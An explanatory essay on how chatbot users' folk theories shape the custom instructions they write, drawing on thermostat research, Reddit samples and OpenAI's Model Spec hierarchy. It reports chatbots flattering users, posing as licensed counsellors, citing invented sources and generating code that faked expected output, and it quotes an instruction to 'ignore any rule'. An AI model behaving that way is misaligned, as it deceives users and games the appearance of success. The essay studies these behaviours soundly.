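# How users' beliefs about chatbots shape the instructions they write to change them

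## What are folk theories, and where do a user's instructions go?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people save instructions that apply to every later conversation, such as to use metric units or give shorter answers. Users write these in a settings field that several products call custom instructions, often because something about the chatbot annoys them. What they write depends on why they think the chatbot behaves as it does. Researchers call this kind of everyday explanation a folk theory. Many folk theories are wrong by an engineer's standard, but instructions based on them can still work, because a mistaken belief can lead someone to do a sensible thing.

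For *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), Clark, Shen and colleagues gathered 128 examples of custom instructions that users had posted on Reddit. One reads "im not american, do not put units in american" and then, in capitals, forbids any mention of Fahrenheit, miles, pounds, yards or inches. The chatbot had presumably kept answering in units this user does not use. The user never explains why, but seems to believe that the chatbot assumes everyone is American until told otherwise, and the instruction follows from that belief. We don't know whether it worked, because Clark and colleagues studied the instructions, not the chatbots' replies.

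A user with a complaint about a chatbot decides what is causing the problem, writes an instruction to fix it, and sees whether the chatbot changes. This process can fail at any step. The user may misjudge the cause, identify it correctly but word the instruction badly, or do both well and find that the chatbot behaves as before.

### Two theories of the thermostat

The idea of a folk theory long predates chatbots. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) called such a theory "folk" because a social group shares it and its members learn it from daily experience or from each other. He called it a "theory" because it contains abstractions, which people apply to similar situations, use to make predictions and act on. He contrasted folk theories with institutional theories, which specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

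Kempton chose home thermostats because nobody has to study them in school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day and so must have some idea of what they are doing. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy in general and eight narrower interviews with 12 people about comfort and the thermostat. He also had hourly thermostat readings that Princeton University researchers had collected over two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

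Two theories came out of the interviews. Holders of the feedback theory believe that the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer, not harder. Holders of the valve theory believe that the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to a car's gas pedal, saying that the further you push the lever, the more power the system puts out. When he was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get warm fast, though he felt rather guilty about it. He called himself ignorant about thermostats, but he described a complete theory and matching rules for operating them.

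The valve theory is false for these furnaces, but it is common. Two of the 12 people in the focused interviews held it in full, and at least three more held it in part. In a Welsh study of 38 homes that Kempton cites, 62% of residents thought a cold house would reach the desired temperature sooner with the thermostat turned all the way up. From these two small samples and a small student survey, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory.

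The thermostat readings from New Jersey fit the same division. In one house, the setting changed when people got up, left, came home or ate. In another, it changed nearly every hour that anyone was awake, ranging from 61°F to 85°F (16°C to 29°C). Kempton thought the second household held the valve theory, although he could not interview them and admitted that a family disagreement over the temperature would produce the same pattern.

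He found that the false theory often led people to do the right thing. Valve theorists turn the dial up on colder days. Under the feedback theory, this is pointless, but in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder when the weather does. When valve theorists come home to a cold house, they set the dial above normal for a while. The furnace heats no faster, but clothes, skin and walls warm up more slowly than the air, so the extra heat does make people comfortable sooner. Valve theorists also expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, which is correct. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that reheating the house in the morning would cancel the savings. He understood the device better but reached the wrong conclusion because he lacked a second theory about how houses lose heat.

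Kempton did see drawbacks to the valve theory. It encourages people to adjust the thermostat needlessly, and a person who forgets to turn the dial back down wastes energy. It is also hard to correct, because a learner can refine the feedback theory by adding detail but has to give up the valve theory altogether. Bill worked out a partial feedback theory during his interview, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it. Kempton left open whether people would benefit from switching to the feedback theory.

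### From thermostats to feeds

Researchers in human–computer interaction use a second term, mental model, for a person's internal picture of how a system behaves. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, explain that a mental model need not match the machinery inside. People can run a refrigerator without understanding its cooling cycle, but their mental model must let them work out what their actions would do. Folk theories are looser and broader, and include suspicions about what a system's makers want. Researchers who study mental models usually measure them, often by how well people predict the system, while those who collect folk theories mostly want to know how users see the system, regardless of whether the users are right.

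People also form folk theories about social media feeds, the ranked streams of posts that platforms show each user. Platforms tend not to explain exactly how they rank these posts. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied users' theories about how to control what their feeds showed them. Michael DeVito and colleagues studied people who resisted the replacement of a chronological feed because they feared what an algorithm would do to it. In their review of this research, Popowski and colleagues also describe users who believe a platform restricts people of certain identities, and others who think a feed reflects their personality. People borrow theories from other users, hold several that conflict, and keep some that the feed's behaviour contradicts. They have far less to check their theories against than Bill had with his thermostat, which had one dial and controlled a furnace he could hear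 at night in his parents' house.

People can predict what even a complex algorithm will do under some conditions, though. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a single idea that they already had and applied it roughly as they would. This held even for algorithms built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. When one of those conditions failed, people did little better than chance, even if the algorithm only counted words. The experiment dealt with feeds, but the reasoning plausibly applies to chatbot instructions too. A user who doesn't know how a language model works may predict the effect of "use metric units" quite well but the effect of "be more rigorous" quite badly.

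### A saved instruction as a program

Chatbot users can write down what they want, whereas feed users mostly influence the ranking by what they click, post or hide. Writing instructions for a chatbot is close to what computer scientists call end-user programming, in which people who aren't professional programmers make software do what they want for their own use, for example by writing a spreadsheet formula. In *Knoll*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) trace a long effort to let ordinary people adapt their software, and note that language models have made this easier because people can now describe the change in plain language.

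The metric-only instruction resembles a program in that it stays in force after the user has stopped thinking about it and applies to questions the user never foresaw. It can have bugs for the same reason. The user wrote it with recipes and distances in mind, but it forbids the word "pounds" even if the user later asks about rents in London. A capable model will very probably see that "pounds" there means money, but the instruction does not make that exception.

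But instructions to a chatbot also differ from programs. A program that violates its language's syntax stops with an error message, while a chatbot accepts any text. The French company Mistral warns in its documentation, *Set custom instructions*, that a user who saves "always respond in French" and then asks in English, expecting English, will get inconsistent results, but no warning appears when the user saves the instruction. The same input can also give different outputs, because chatbots usually pick each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. A single good or bad reply is therefore weak evidence of whether an instruction works.

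Clark and colleagues examined ChatGPT and Claude and found that neither let users check whether a preference had affected a given reply. Kempton had observed that people adopt the feedback theory on their own once they can see the heating system operate. Chatbot users could not see the system operate in a comparable way, and those in the Reddit sample formed their own theories instead. They pictured the model as a bundle of bad defaults to switch off, an expert to summon, or a machine with settings to adjust.

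### What reaches the model

A saved instruction is stored as text and has no effect until the user sends a message and the product assembles an input for the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines this input as a list of messages, each labeled by source. "System" marks text from OpenAI, "developer" marks text from whoever built the application, and "user" marks what the person types. The list also includes the model's earlier replies and the output of tools such as web search. The application, not the model, attaches the labels.

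The standing instruction becomes more text in the same input. Mistral states that its product includes custom instructions in the context for every task, along with the prompt, any attached files and other material. Zhao and colleagues describe how ChatGPT adds memories, the notes it keeps from past conversations, when it generates a reply. The input also includes the system prompt, a set of directions from the provider or developer that users usually don't see. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that most providers keep theirs confidential and even direct the model not to reveal it.

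The model then breaks all of this into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces the reply from them piece by piece. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, so a standing instruction teaches the chatbot nothing lasting and has to be sent again with every message. Added text can still change replies a good deal. Knoll, a browser extension built by Zhao and colleagues, adds users' saved passages to the questions they ask a chatbot. For questions that needed outside knowledge, human judges preferred the answers with Knoll to those of the unaided GPT-4o model 81.5% of the time.

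However, OpenAI states on its help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that it also uses information from people's custom instructions to improve its models, for instance to teach them to adapt to instructions "without overdoing it". Users can opt out. Such training may shape a later model, but it is not how a saved instruction affects today's reply.

The products differ in details that a user could easily get wrong. OpenAI limits instructions to 1,500 characters on its cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others. Mistral applies a changed instruction only to new tasks. According to one part of OpenAI's help page, changes reach existing conversations immediately, but according to another, they show only in future ones. Requests typed into the chat can be lost, because ChatGPT shortens a conversation that grows too long for the model to process. It prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts,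 and the user may not know what it has dropped.

### Which instruction wins

With so many authors in one input, instructions will collide. Neumann and colleagues give a simple case. The system prompt forbids copyrighted content, the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, and the model refuses. Providers publish rules for such conflicts, and OpenAI, which calls its rules the chain of command, set them out at length in the 2025 Model Spec:

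| Level | Who writes at this level | Can a user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | No |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | No |
| Developer | The maker of an application, plus some defaults in the Spec | No |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | Yes, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults in the Spec | Yes, even by implication |
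| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's own earlier replies | Nothing to override |

When instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. If the metric-only user asks in the chat for a distance in miles, the model should answer in miles, which is presumably what the user would want. If the model is unable to carry out an instruction, it should tell the user. But if an instruction conflicts with a higher-level one, the model should typically just ignore the lower-level one, so a system prompt can override a user's instruction without the user knowing.

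The two lowest levels of defaults matter most to people with complaints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes tone and style as guidelines, which a model may drop on a hint from the context. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit request can override, so that they don't change unnoticed. But OpenAI also promises in the Spec that "customization" of ChatGPT will never override any principle above the guideline level. The passage does not specify whether this covers custom instructions. If it does, a saved sentence could change the chatbot's tone and style but not its objectivity, while the same sentence typed into the chat could change both.

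These rules are still largely current. OpenAI introduced a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

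The German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under the new rules on memory in OpenAI's Model Spec, a preference the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. The model should also not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. A complaint about Fahrenheit in one chat should therefore not become a standing instruction unless the user, for example, saves it in the settings. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style so that users' preferences decide more.

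Mistral's order of precedence is simpler. An active Skill, a package of directions for one kind of task, takes precedence over custom instructions. Project instructions apply together with custom instructions. Custom instructions don't change how tools run, so a user can change how the chatbot presents data from a company database, but not which data it fetches.

Neumann and colleagues place users' own settings at the bottom of the hierarchy, below instructions that users can't read or change. Those instructions can also shift without notice. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI revised the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within one week, adding and deleting lines about political incorrectness. A user who had left their settings alone could have found Grok behaving differently by the end of that week, and might well have blamed the model or their own wording.

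All these rules describe what a provider wants its models to do. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the document and partly because models can apply what they learned to new situations in unintended ways. Finding out how often models obey standing instructions therefore requires measurement.

### Three tests for an instruction

Users tend to ask whether an instruction "worked", which can mean several things. The narrowest is compliance, or whether the reply follows the instruction as worded. The question can also be about the user's aim, which is the result they wanted from the instruction, or about side effects, which are changes it causes that nobody asked for.

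Suppose the metric-only user rents a car in Florida and asks how fast they may drive on the motorway. The chatbot answers that the limit is about 113 kilometres an hour. This follows the instruction, but the road signs are marked 70, so the user, who banned American units to get numbers they could use, has one that doesn't match the signs. An answer such as "eight kilometres (five miles)" can also break the instruction and give the user what they need. Kempton judged the valve theory by whether it kept people warm at a reasonable cost. The test of aim similarly judges an instruction by whether it serves the user's purpose, whatever one thinks of the theory behind it.

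Side effects are harder to notice because they appear in requests unrelated to the original complaint. Zhao and colleagues found one when a student asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar of an essay. Knoll had added the assignment guidelines to the request because they looked relevant, and ChatGPT edited the essay's content as well.

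## How do users explain a chatbot's misbehaviour?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults in the United States what a chatbot does when it receives a question. Nearly half (45%) said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% said that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned, which the education researcher Mishra (2026) counts as the correct answer in *How do people think AI works?*. Mishra reanalysed the published data and found that regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database.

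These beliefs would lead people to explain the same mistake in different ways. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database may blame a wrong answer on a bad entry or a careless search, and tell the chatbot to look again. The third of respondents who thought AI learns to write from rules that programmers wrote down might look for the faulty rule. People who think a chatbot predicts words are better prepared for an answer that sounds right but is false.

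The poll is limited evidence of how users explain misbehaviour. It offered a short list of answers and did not ask respondents to explain a particular failure, and 42% of them had never used a chatbot. The database answer is also closer to the truth than it seems, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. But people do not seem to learn much about how chatbots fail by using them. Users were slightly less likely than non-users (49% versus 52%) to know that chatbots can make things up.

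### Where the explanations come from

For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople and sorted their folk theories about chatbots into three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users expect of it. Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories then shaped how people dealt with the chatbots.

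Technical terms can easily mislead. A person who hears "machine learning" could reasonably conclude that the chatbot learns from every conversation, although conversations don't change its weights. In the poll Mishra analysed, 21% thought an AI "hallucination" meant the system was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the system. When people have no technical term, they borrow one from human life. In *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used words such as "thinking".

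Users learn more specific lessons from experience, and these can conflict. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, found that users became more cautious after a chatbot gave them deceptive information but trusted the technology more once they saw advantages in using it. A user who has both experiences might become either more cautious or more trusting.

People may also choose an analogy because it helps them persuade others. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a doctoral student, a native Burmese speaker, who had to defend the use of ChatGPT to a sceptical committee. The student compared it to a calculator and to statistical software, which nobody on a committee would object to. Kempton's interviewee Bill had no such need to persuade anyone when he compared his thermostat to a gas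 pedal.

Beliefs also come from what other people say about chatbots. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The rest watched no video. Everyone then rated how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings.

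The companion effect appeared again nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people. Chen and colleagues also had participants look up facts using a language model's answers, and the machine video made them less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Participants gave their ratings soon after watching, so the effect may fade. Still, a few minutes of the companion video made people more inclined to see a mind in the chatbot, and the machine video did not reduce that inclination.

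### Who gets the blame

To explain why a chatbot misbehaves, a user has to decide who or what is responsible, and they may not think of every possibility. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to start booking a New York hotel through Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and then to draw where their information went.

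The drawings of Gemini fell into four types. Nine people drew the chatbot sending their details straight to the booking service, with no separate role for Google. Four drew the chatbot as the main party, exchanging data with Google. Four drew it as an interface through which they dealt with Google, and four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing. These differences affected trust. One man who saw the two as the same refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another participant thought Google handled data more strictly than its chatbot did.

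With ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew the chatbot dealing directly with the travel company Expedia, and none included OpenAI. Wang and colleagues link this simpler picture to participants' greater trust in ChatGPT and fewer concerns about it. It could also affect how people explain bad behaviour, because a user who doesn't think of OpenAI is less likely to consider its system prompt or training decisions, and more likely to blame the chatbot itself or their own wording. However, Wang and colleagues asked how personal data flows in a hotel booking, and the same people might well have thought of OpenAI if asked why ChatGPT flatters them.

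In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29, about bad chatbot behaviour, and many blamed the company. The interviews covered 11 scenarios, each with one neutral reply and one manipulative reply, which might flatter the user or push a product. The researchers wrote the replies, basing the manipulative ones on real incidents, so participants were judging scripted replies rather than a chatbot they had used for months.

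Participants blamed different parties for different failures. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it listed academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Participants presumably saw the false licence as somebody's decision and the false references as more of a malfunction. In the flattery scenario, six people blamed the user, and one of them complained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

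What users blame for a chatbot's misbehaviour affects whether they write an instruction at all. Some participants would have told the chatbot "please, no advertising" or asked for "just the facts, no extra promotion or flattery". Others thought this was pointless. One said of a politically slanted answer that you can't change the model, so you can only stop using it. People who think this way write no custom instructions, so collections of posted instructions, such as the Reddit sample that Clark and colleagues gathered, overrepresent users who think an instruction might help.

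Some users don't explain a chatbot's misbehaviour because they don't notice it. When the chatbot flattered the user with a very generous guess at their IQ, only 17 of the 34 participants recognized the reply as manipulative, even though the interviewers asked about manipulation in every scenario. One participant, who gave herself the lowest score for understanding AI, said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right" and that she belonged in the top 1–2%. But Shi and colleagues found no consistent link across the group between self-rated understanding of AI and the ability to spot manipulation.

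### A person and a tool at once

Shi and colleagues found that participants explained the chatbot's flattering and authoritative replies in three ways. Some thought the system was trying to persuade them. Others said it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the model has no inner life but still described its replies as if it cared about them or felt disappointed. Shi and colleagues suggest that each view carries a risk. People who see an intention may trust the chatbot as they would a person, while people who see only text prediction may resist its influence but miss subtle manipulation. These risks are plausible, but the study did not test them.

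Viana and colleagues found the same mixture among 36 graduate students at an American research university, nearly all of whom used language models regularly. In interviews between May and September 2025, 28 described the model as a tool and 25 described it as something like a person. Twenty switched between the two descriptions.

One of these students asked for a recipe using only the ingredients in the kitchen, and three times the model suggested buying more. The student responded with more precise prompts, and sometimes rude ones. The student called the model "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities" but also referred to it as "he", thanked it and felt bad about being rude. Another student, annoyed by repeated errors in code, pleaded with the model to stop, then added that of course it was not human.

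Viana and colleagues think that users switch views because seeing the chatbot as a tool keeps their expectations realistic, and seeing it as a person makes correcting it easier to bear. That may be true of some students, but the one with the recipe said, "I still feel like I have to respect it", which sounds more like a habit than a strategy. Earlier research, which Viana and colleagues cite, found that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even when they know the machines aren't people.

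The theory someone gives in an interview may not be the one they act on when a chatbot annoys them. A student who could pass Mishra's quiz may still write a saved instruction that pleads with the model or scolds it.

Different explanations can lead users to write different instructions. A doctoral student who used ChatGPT for statistics told Viana and colleagues about a graph that stayed the same whatever data went into it. The code contained a function that generated the expected output or, in the student's words, "what it knew I wanted". A user who thinks the chatbot was eager to please might write "be honest with me". One who thinks it just produced code that fitted the request might write "read all values from the data file and never generate any". It is easier to check whether the chatbot followed the second instruction, though a user with the first explanation could write it too.

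### Six half-truths

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) provides a useful standard for judging these beliefs because Lin, a psychologist, recognises some truth in each. Lin argues that people usually go wrong by mistaking one real feature of these systems for the whole. Researchers and policymakers make this mistake too, as does the public.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
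|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Developers first train models to predict the next piece of text | Later training, tools and the surrounding product change what the system can do |
| It is the average of the internet | Models learn from a huge body of text which continuations are likely | Prompts and settings decide which of those continuations appear, so bland prose is partly a product choice |
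| It just repeats its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | They also recombine what they have learned |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Some products store notes about users, while the weights stay fixed | Information can sit in the weights, in the current conversation or in separate storage |
| Its safety training is a filter over a neutral core | Products can have separate filters as well | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
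| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models perform many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is not evidence of beliefs or desires |

Lin drew these examples from public debate, earlier research and publishers' policies on AI, so we can't tell from the list how many chatbot users believe each one. Word prediction was the correct answer in the poll, but Lin's first misconception is that it is a complete account. A user who knows only that chatbots predict words cannot explain why they flatter people, since most text on the internet does not flatter its reader. To explain the flattery, the user also needs to know about the training that chatbots get after they learn to predict words.

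In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare or rate a model's replies and developers adjust its weights to favour the kind that people prefer. Lin objects to calling this a filter because there is no untouched model underneath. This conflicts with the view of users in the Reddit sample who pictured a set of bad defaults they could switch off. Their instruction may change the reply, but the old tendency remains in the weights and could return when the instruction has less influence.

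Users make different mistakes depending on how they misunderstand a chatbot's memory. A user who thinks the chatbot remembers everything may correct it once in a chat and expect the correction to last. One who thinks it remembers nothing may not suspect that a note saved months ago is affecting today's answer. Lin advises asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it.

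### "It keeps agreeing with me"

Suppose a user shows a chatbot several business plans and it praises all of them. The user complains that it keeps agreeing with them. The user could explain its behaviour in at least four ways, and each explanation suggests a different instruction.

The user may think that the chatbot wants to please. One of Shi's participants came close to this view when he called the system a "sycophant" for its flattering reply. The obvious remedy is to address that motive: "You don't need to be nice to me. I won't be offended if you tell me I'm wrong." Lin would say that this attributes a desire to the model because of its style. But the theory usefully predicts that the chatbot will agree more when it can tell what the user hopes to hear. Like Kempton's valve theorists, a user who believes this may learn to do something sensible for a doubtful reason, such as asking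 about a plan without saying whose it is.

A user who has read about how companies train chatbots may say that this one learned to agree because people approved of agreement. Shi and colleagues give a similar account, in which a reward model used in training often gives higher scores to replies that seem helpful, and this can teach the chatbot to flatter people whether or not they deserve it. A user who believes this has little reason to reassure the chatbot, since it may not be worried. They might instead prescribe a procedure, such as "give the two strongest objections to any plan before you say what is good about it". Or they might decide that nothing they write can undo the training, and give up.

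A user might also think the company has told the chatbot to be supportive, and write something like "ignore any rule about being encouraging". Under OpenAI's published hierarchy, this instruction could override a default about tone, but not an explicit line in a system message. If no such rule exists, the model may still become less encouraging because the instruction makes clear what the user wants.

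Finally, the user may believe that the chatbot has learned their taste over months of conversation. They would then delete its saved memories, start a new chat or tell it to disregard what it knows about them. These fixes make sense if the product has stored notes about their opinions, or if the current conversation is full of those opinions. They make less sense if the user imagines that the model itself has changed. If the user asks the same question in several new chats with memory switched off and the chatbot praises the plan just as warmly, its memory of them is probably not the main cause.

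The user could also be the cause, since "Isn't this a good plan?" invites a different answer from "What is wrong with this plan?" Six of Shi's participants blamed the user in the flattery scenario, but they meant that people should be less trusting, not that they should ask better questions. Some plans are also good, so the chatbot's praise may be deserved.

These explanations can all be true at once. A company may train a model on people's approval, the model may then behave as if it were eager to please, and it may learn from stored notes which opinions to agree with. A user who settles on one cause may fix only that part of the problem. A user who believed any of the four explanations might also write "Do not just agree with me", so an instruction alone is weak evidence of what its author believed.

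### Asking the chatbot why

A user who can't decide between these explanations might ask the chatbot why it keeps agreeing with them. It will almost certainly give a fluent answer. But the conversation usually contains no full record of how the model arrived at its earlier replies, and the model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else. How reliable the explanation is depends largely on what caused the behaviour.

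The chatbot is best placed to help when the cause is text in its input. For example, if the product has added a saved memory that the user dislikes criticism, the chatbot can quote it. The user can then check the settings for that memory, delete it and ask again.

A company rule is harder to uncover. The model may have the system prompt in its input, but Neumann and colleagues found that it is usually told not to reveal it. If the chatbot replies that nobody has told it to be supportive, the user has learned very little about whether such a rule exists.

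Approval during training isn't recorded in the conversation. The model may still generate this explanation, since people have written a lot about how chatbots learn to flatter. The explanation may be right in general, but that doesn't show that it accounts for the praise of this business plan. An answer such as "I wanted to be supportive" is even harder to assess, because it describes the behaviour in human terms and gives the user nothing to check.

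When a user asks a chatbot to account for an answer, the reply can add another error. One of Shi's participants said that ChatGPT often gave her a link whose content did not match what it had told her, and if she asked which article the information came from, it would "name a wrong one". She asked about a source rather than a motive, but like users who ask about motives, she wanted to find out where the answer came from. She could discover the error because she could read the article.

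The wording of a user's question may also affect the chatbot's answer. "Are you agreeing with me because OpenAI told you to?" includes a possible explanation for the behaviour, and a chatbot that agrees too readily may agree with that too. Its answer would look like a confession, and the user might save an instruction to counter a rule that never existed.

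## What do users write to change a chatbot's behaviour?

Researchers can't see most custom instructions because they stay in users' private settings. The best evidence therefore comes from people who post theirs online, such as a Reddit user who told a chatbot not to use American units.

### 128 instructions from Reddit

Clark and colleagues searched four Reddit communities about ChatGPT, Claude and the companies that make them. They looked for discussions of custom instructions or personalization from the previous two years and collected the direct replies longer than 100 characters. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then copied out any custom instruction it found in a reply, which produced the 128 examples.

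Clark and colleagues compared these with a list of ten problems that can arise when a chatbot passes on knowledge. They had drawn the list from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A larger model, GPT-4o, marked which problems each instruction addressed, and two human experts independently checked its labels. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Of the instructions, 92.1% addressed at least one of the ten problems, and 80.3% addressed several.

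| Problem | What one user asked for |
|---|---|
| Good answers require skilful prompting | Reason carefully before every reply |
| The chatbot declines to answer too often or too rarely | Say "I don't know" about anything after September 2021 |
| Answers leave out viewpoints | Give varied viewpoints on contentious topics |
| Answers hedge too much | Leave out moral advice and qualifiers |
| The right answer depends on the setting | Use a formal tone for professional matters |
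| Questions are ambiguous | Ask for details when a question is unclear |
| Answers don't suit the person asking | Match the user's level of understanding |
| The chatbot agrees too readily | Have opinions that can differ from the user's |
| The chatbot doesn't use the right tool | Use code for any task that needs accuracy |
| Sources are missing or unreliable | Support claims with credible citations |

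The instruction about September 2021 shows how a standing instruction can go out of date. The training data of early ChatGPT models ended in that month. A newer model that followed the instruction literally would deny having information that was in its training data.

The percentages are less impressive than they look, because almost any request about the content of answers would fit one of the categories and GPT-4o had been told to look for matches. Some matches are doubtful. For instance, Clark and colleagues count a request for open-ended questions that encourage self-reflection as an attempt to reduce sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini also made mistakes. One of the published examples is just a user's remark about keeping prompts in a browser extension. Still, the examples show that users had run into all ten problems, even without a shared vocabulary for them.

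Many of the instructions are meant to prevent sycophancy, though none uses the word. One user told the chatbot to "have interesting opinions (that don't have to be the same as mine)". Another told it not to affirm anything without a justification, and to challenge the user whenever it could find fault. A chatbot could follow the first instruction by disagreeing about films and still praise every business plan, whereas the second would require it to justify that praise.

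*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT community in the second half of 2025. The study used 73 search terms to find them, because searching only for "sycophancy" would miss many complaints about flattery. Some users were irritated that replies opened with lavish praise for ordinary questions. To stop it, users gave the chatbot a persona or changed the tone of their own requests, for example by issuing commands.

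### Three theories and what they predict

Clark and colleagues inferred three folk theories from the wording of the instructions, which other researchers have since tested on models. Each theory implies a diagnosis of the chatbot's problem and a prediction about what an instruction will do.

The most common theory is that a chatbot's answers are good except for some unwanted default behaviours, which the user must switch off one by one. Clark and colleagues call this "suppressing default behavior". Users who hold this theory ban emojis or write instructions such as "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level". They would predict that forbidding a behaviour by name removes it from every later reply and changes nothing else.

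Banning certain wording could go wrong even if the chatbot obeys. One user in the sample banned any wording that might express remorse, apology or regret. The chatbot may then stop apologising but make just as many mistakes. If a chatbot adds disclaimers mainly when it is likely to be wrong, a user who bans them loses a useful warning.

Other users ask the chatbot to answer as somebody better qualified, for example "Act as the most qualified expert in the given subject". Clark and colleagues call the theory behind this instruction the "expert persona" theory. According to the theory, the model has expert knowledge but normally answers as a generalist, so giving it a role will make its answers more accurate, not just more technical or confident.

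Clark and colleagues suggest that a persona seems to solve several problems, by saving the user from writing a new prompt for each task and by giving the chatbot context for a question. It also often narrows the answer to one person's point of view, which the user may not want. Someone who consults a single imaginary doctor, for example, might never learn that doctors disagree. At least one user in the sample avoided this by asking for a debate among a panel of experts.

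Users who hold the third theory, "parameter configuration", think of the chatbot as a machine with adjustable settings. One defined a verbosity scale, on which V=1 meant brief replies, V=2 detailed answers and V=3 in-depth discussion. Another wrote code-like instructions that set the "temperature" for coding tasks to 0.2 and the tone to formal. These users attribute unwanted behaviour to a setting with the wrong value. They expect the right value to produce the right behaviour precisely and consistently, so that a V=2 answer is always longer than a V=1 answer to the same question.

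However, the two examples assume different things about the chatbot. The verbosity scale is shorthand that the user has explained, so the chatbot only has to interpret it as it would interpret "keep it brief". Temperature is a real setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text, but the software running the model sets it, so writing a temperature in the conversation doesn't change it. A user who has seen a real temperature control in another product could easily think that typing a value into the chat does the same thing. *WORDFLOW* (Wang, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a text editor that lets people adjust the temperature in the same window where they write a prompt.

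### Copied prompts

Some users may have no theory and just copy an instruction that someone recommended. Clark and colleagues call this "prompt sharing folklore". People in a community pass prompts on because they trust the source, not because anyone has measured whether the prompts work. Clark and colleagues did not trace who copied what, so we can't tell how many of the 128 instructions the posters wrote themselves.

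Wordflow's developers describe a similar habit. They compare prompts to magic spells, which people add to their "spell books" without fully understanding why they work. People exchange these prompts in online communities and buy and sell them in marketplaces. Wordflow has its own collection of shared prompts, which users can sort by date or by how many times people have run them. A prompt could therefore rank as popular because many people tried it once and were disappointed.

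Copying a prompt can still be sensible. Wang and colleagues cite "think step by step" as an unintuitive phrase that helped, and people could benefit from it without knowing why, much as Kempton's valve theorists kept warm despite misunderstanding their thermostats. But a copied prompt may not suit the new user's situation. Wang and colleagues imagine a manager who copies a prompt for translating English into Japanese. The chatbot translates "break the ice" as destroying actual ice until she adds that she is writing for American corporate communications.

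The methods some users already use to detect flattery could also help them test whether a prompt they copied has reduced it. Among the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied, one proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini.

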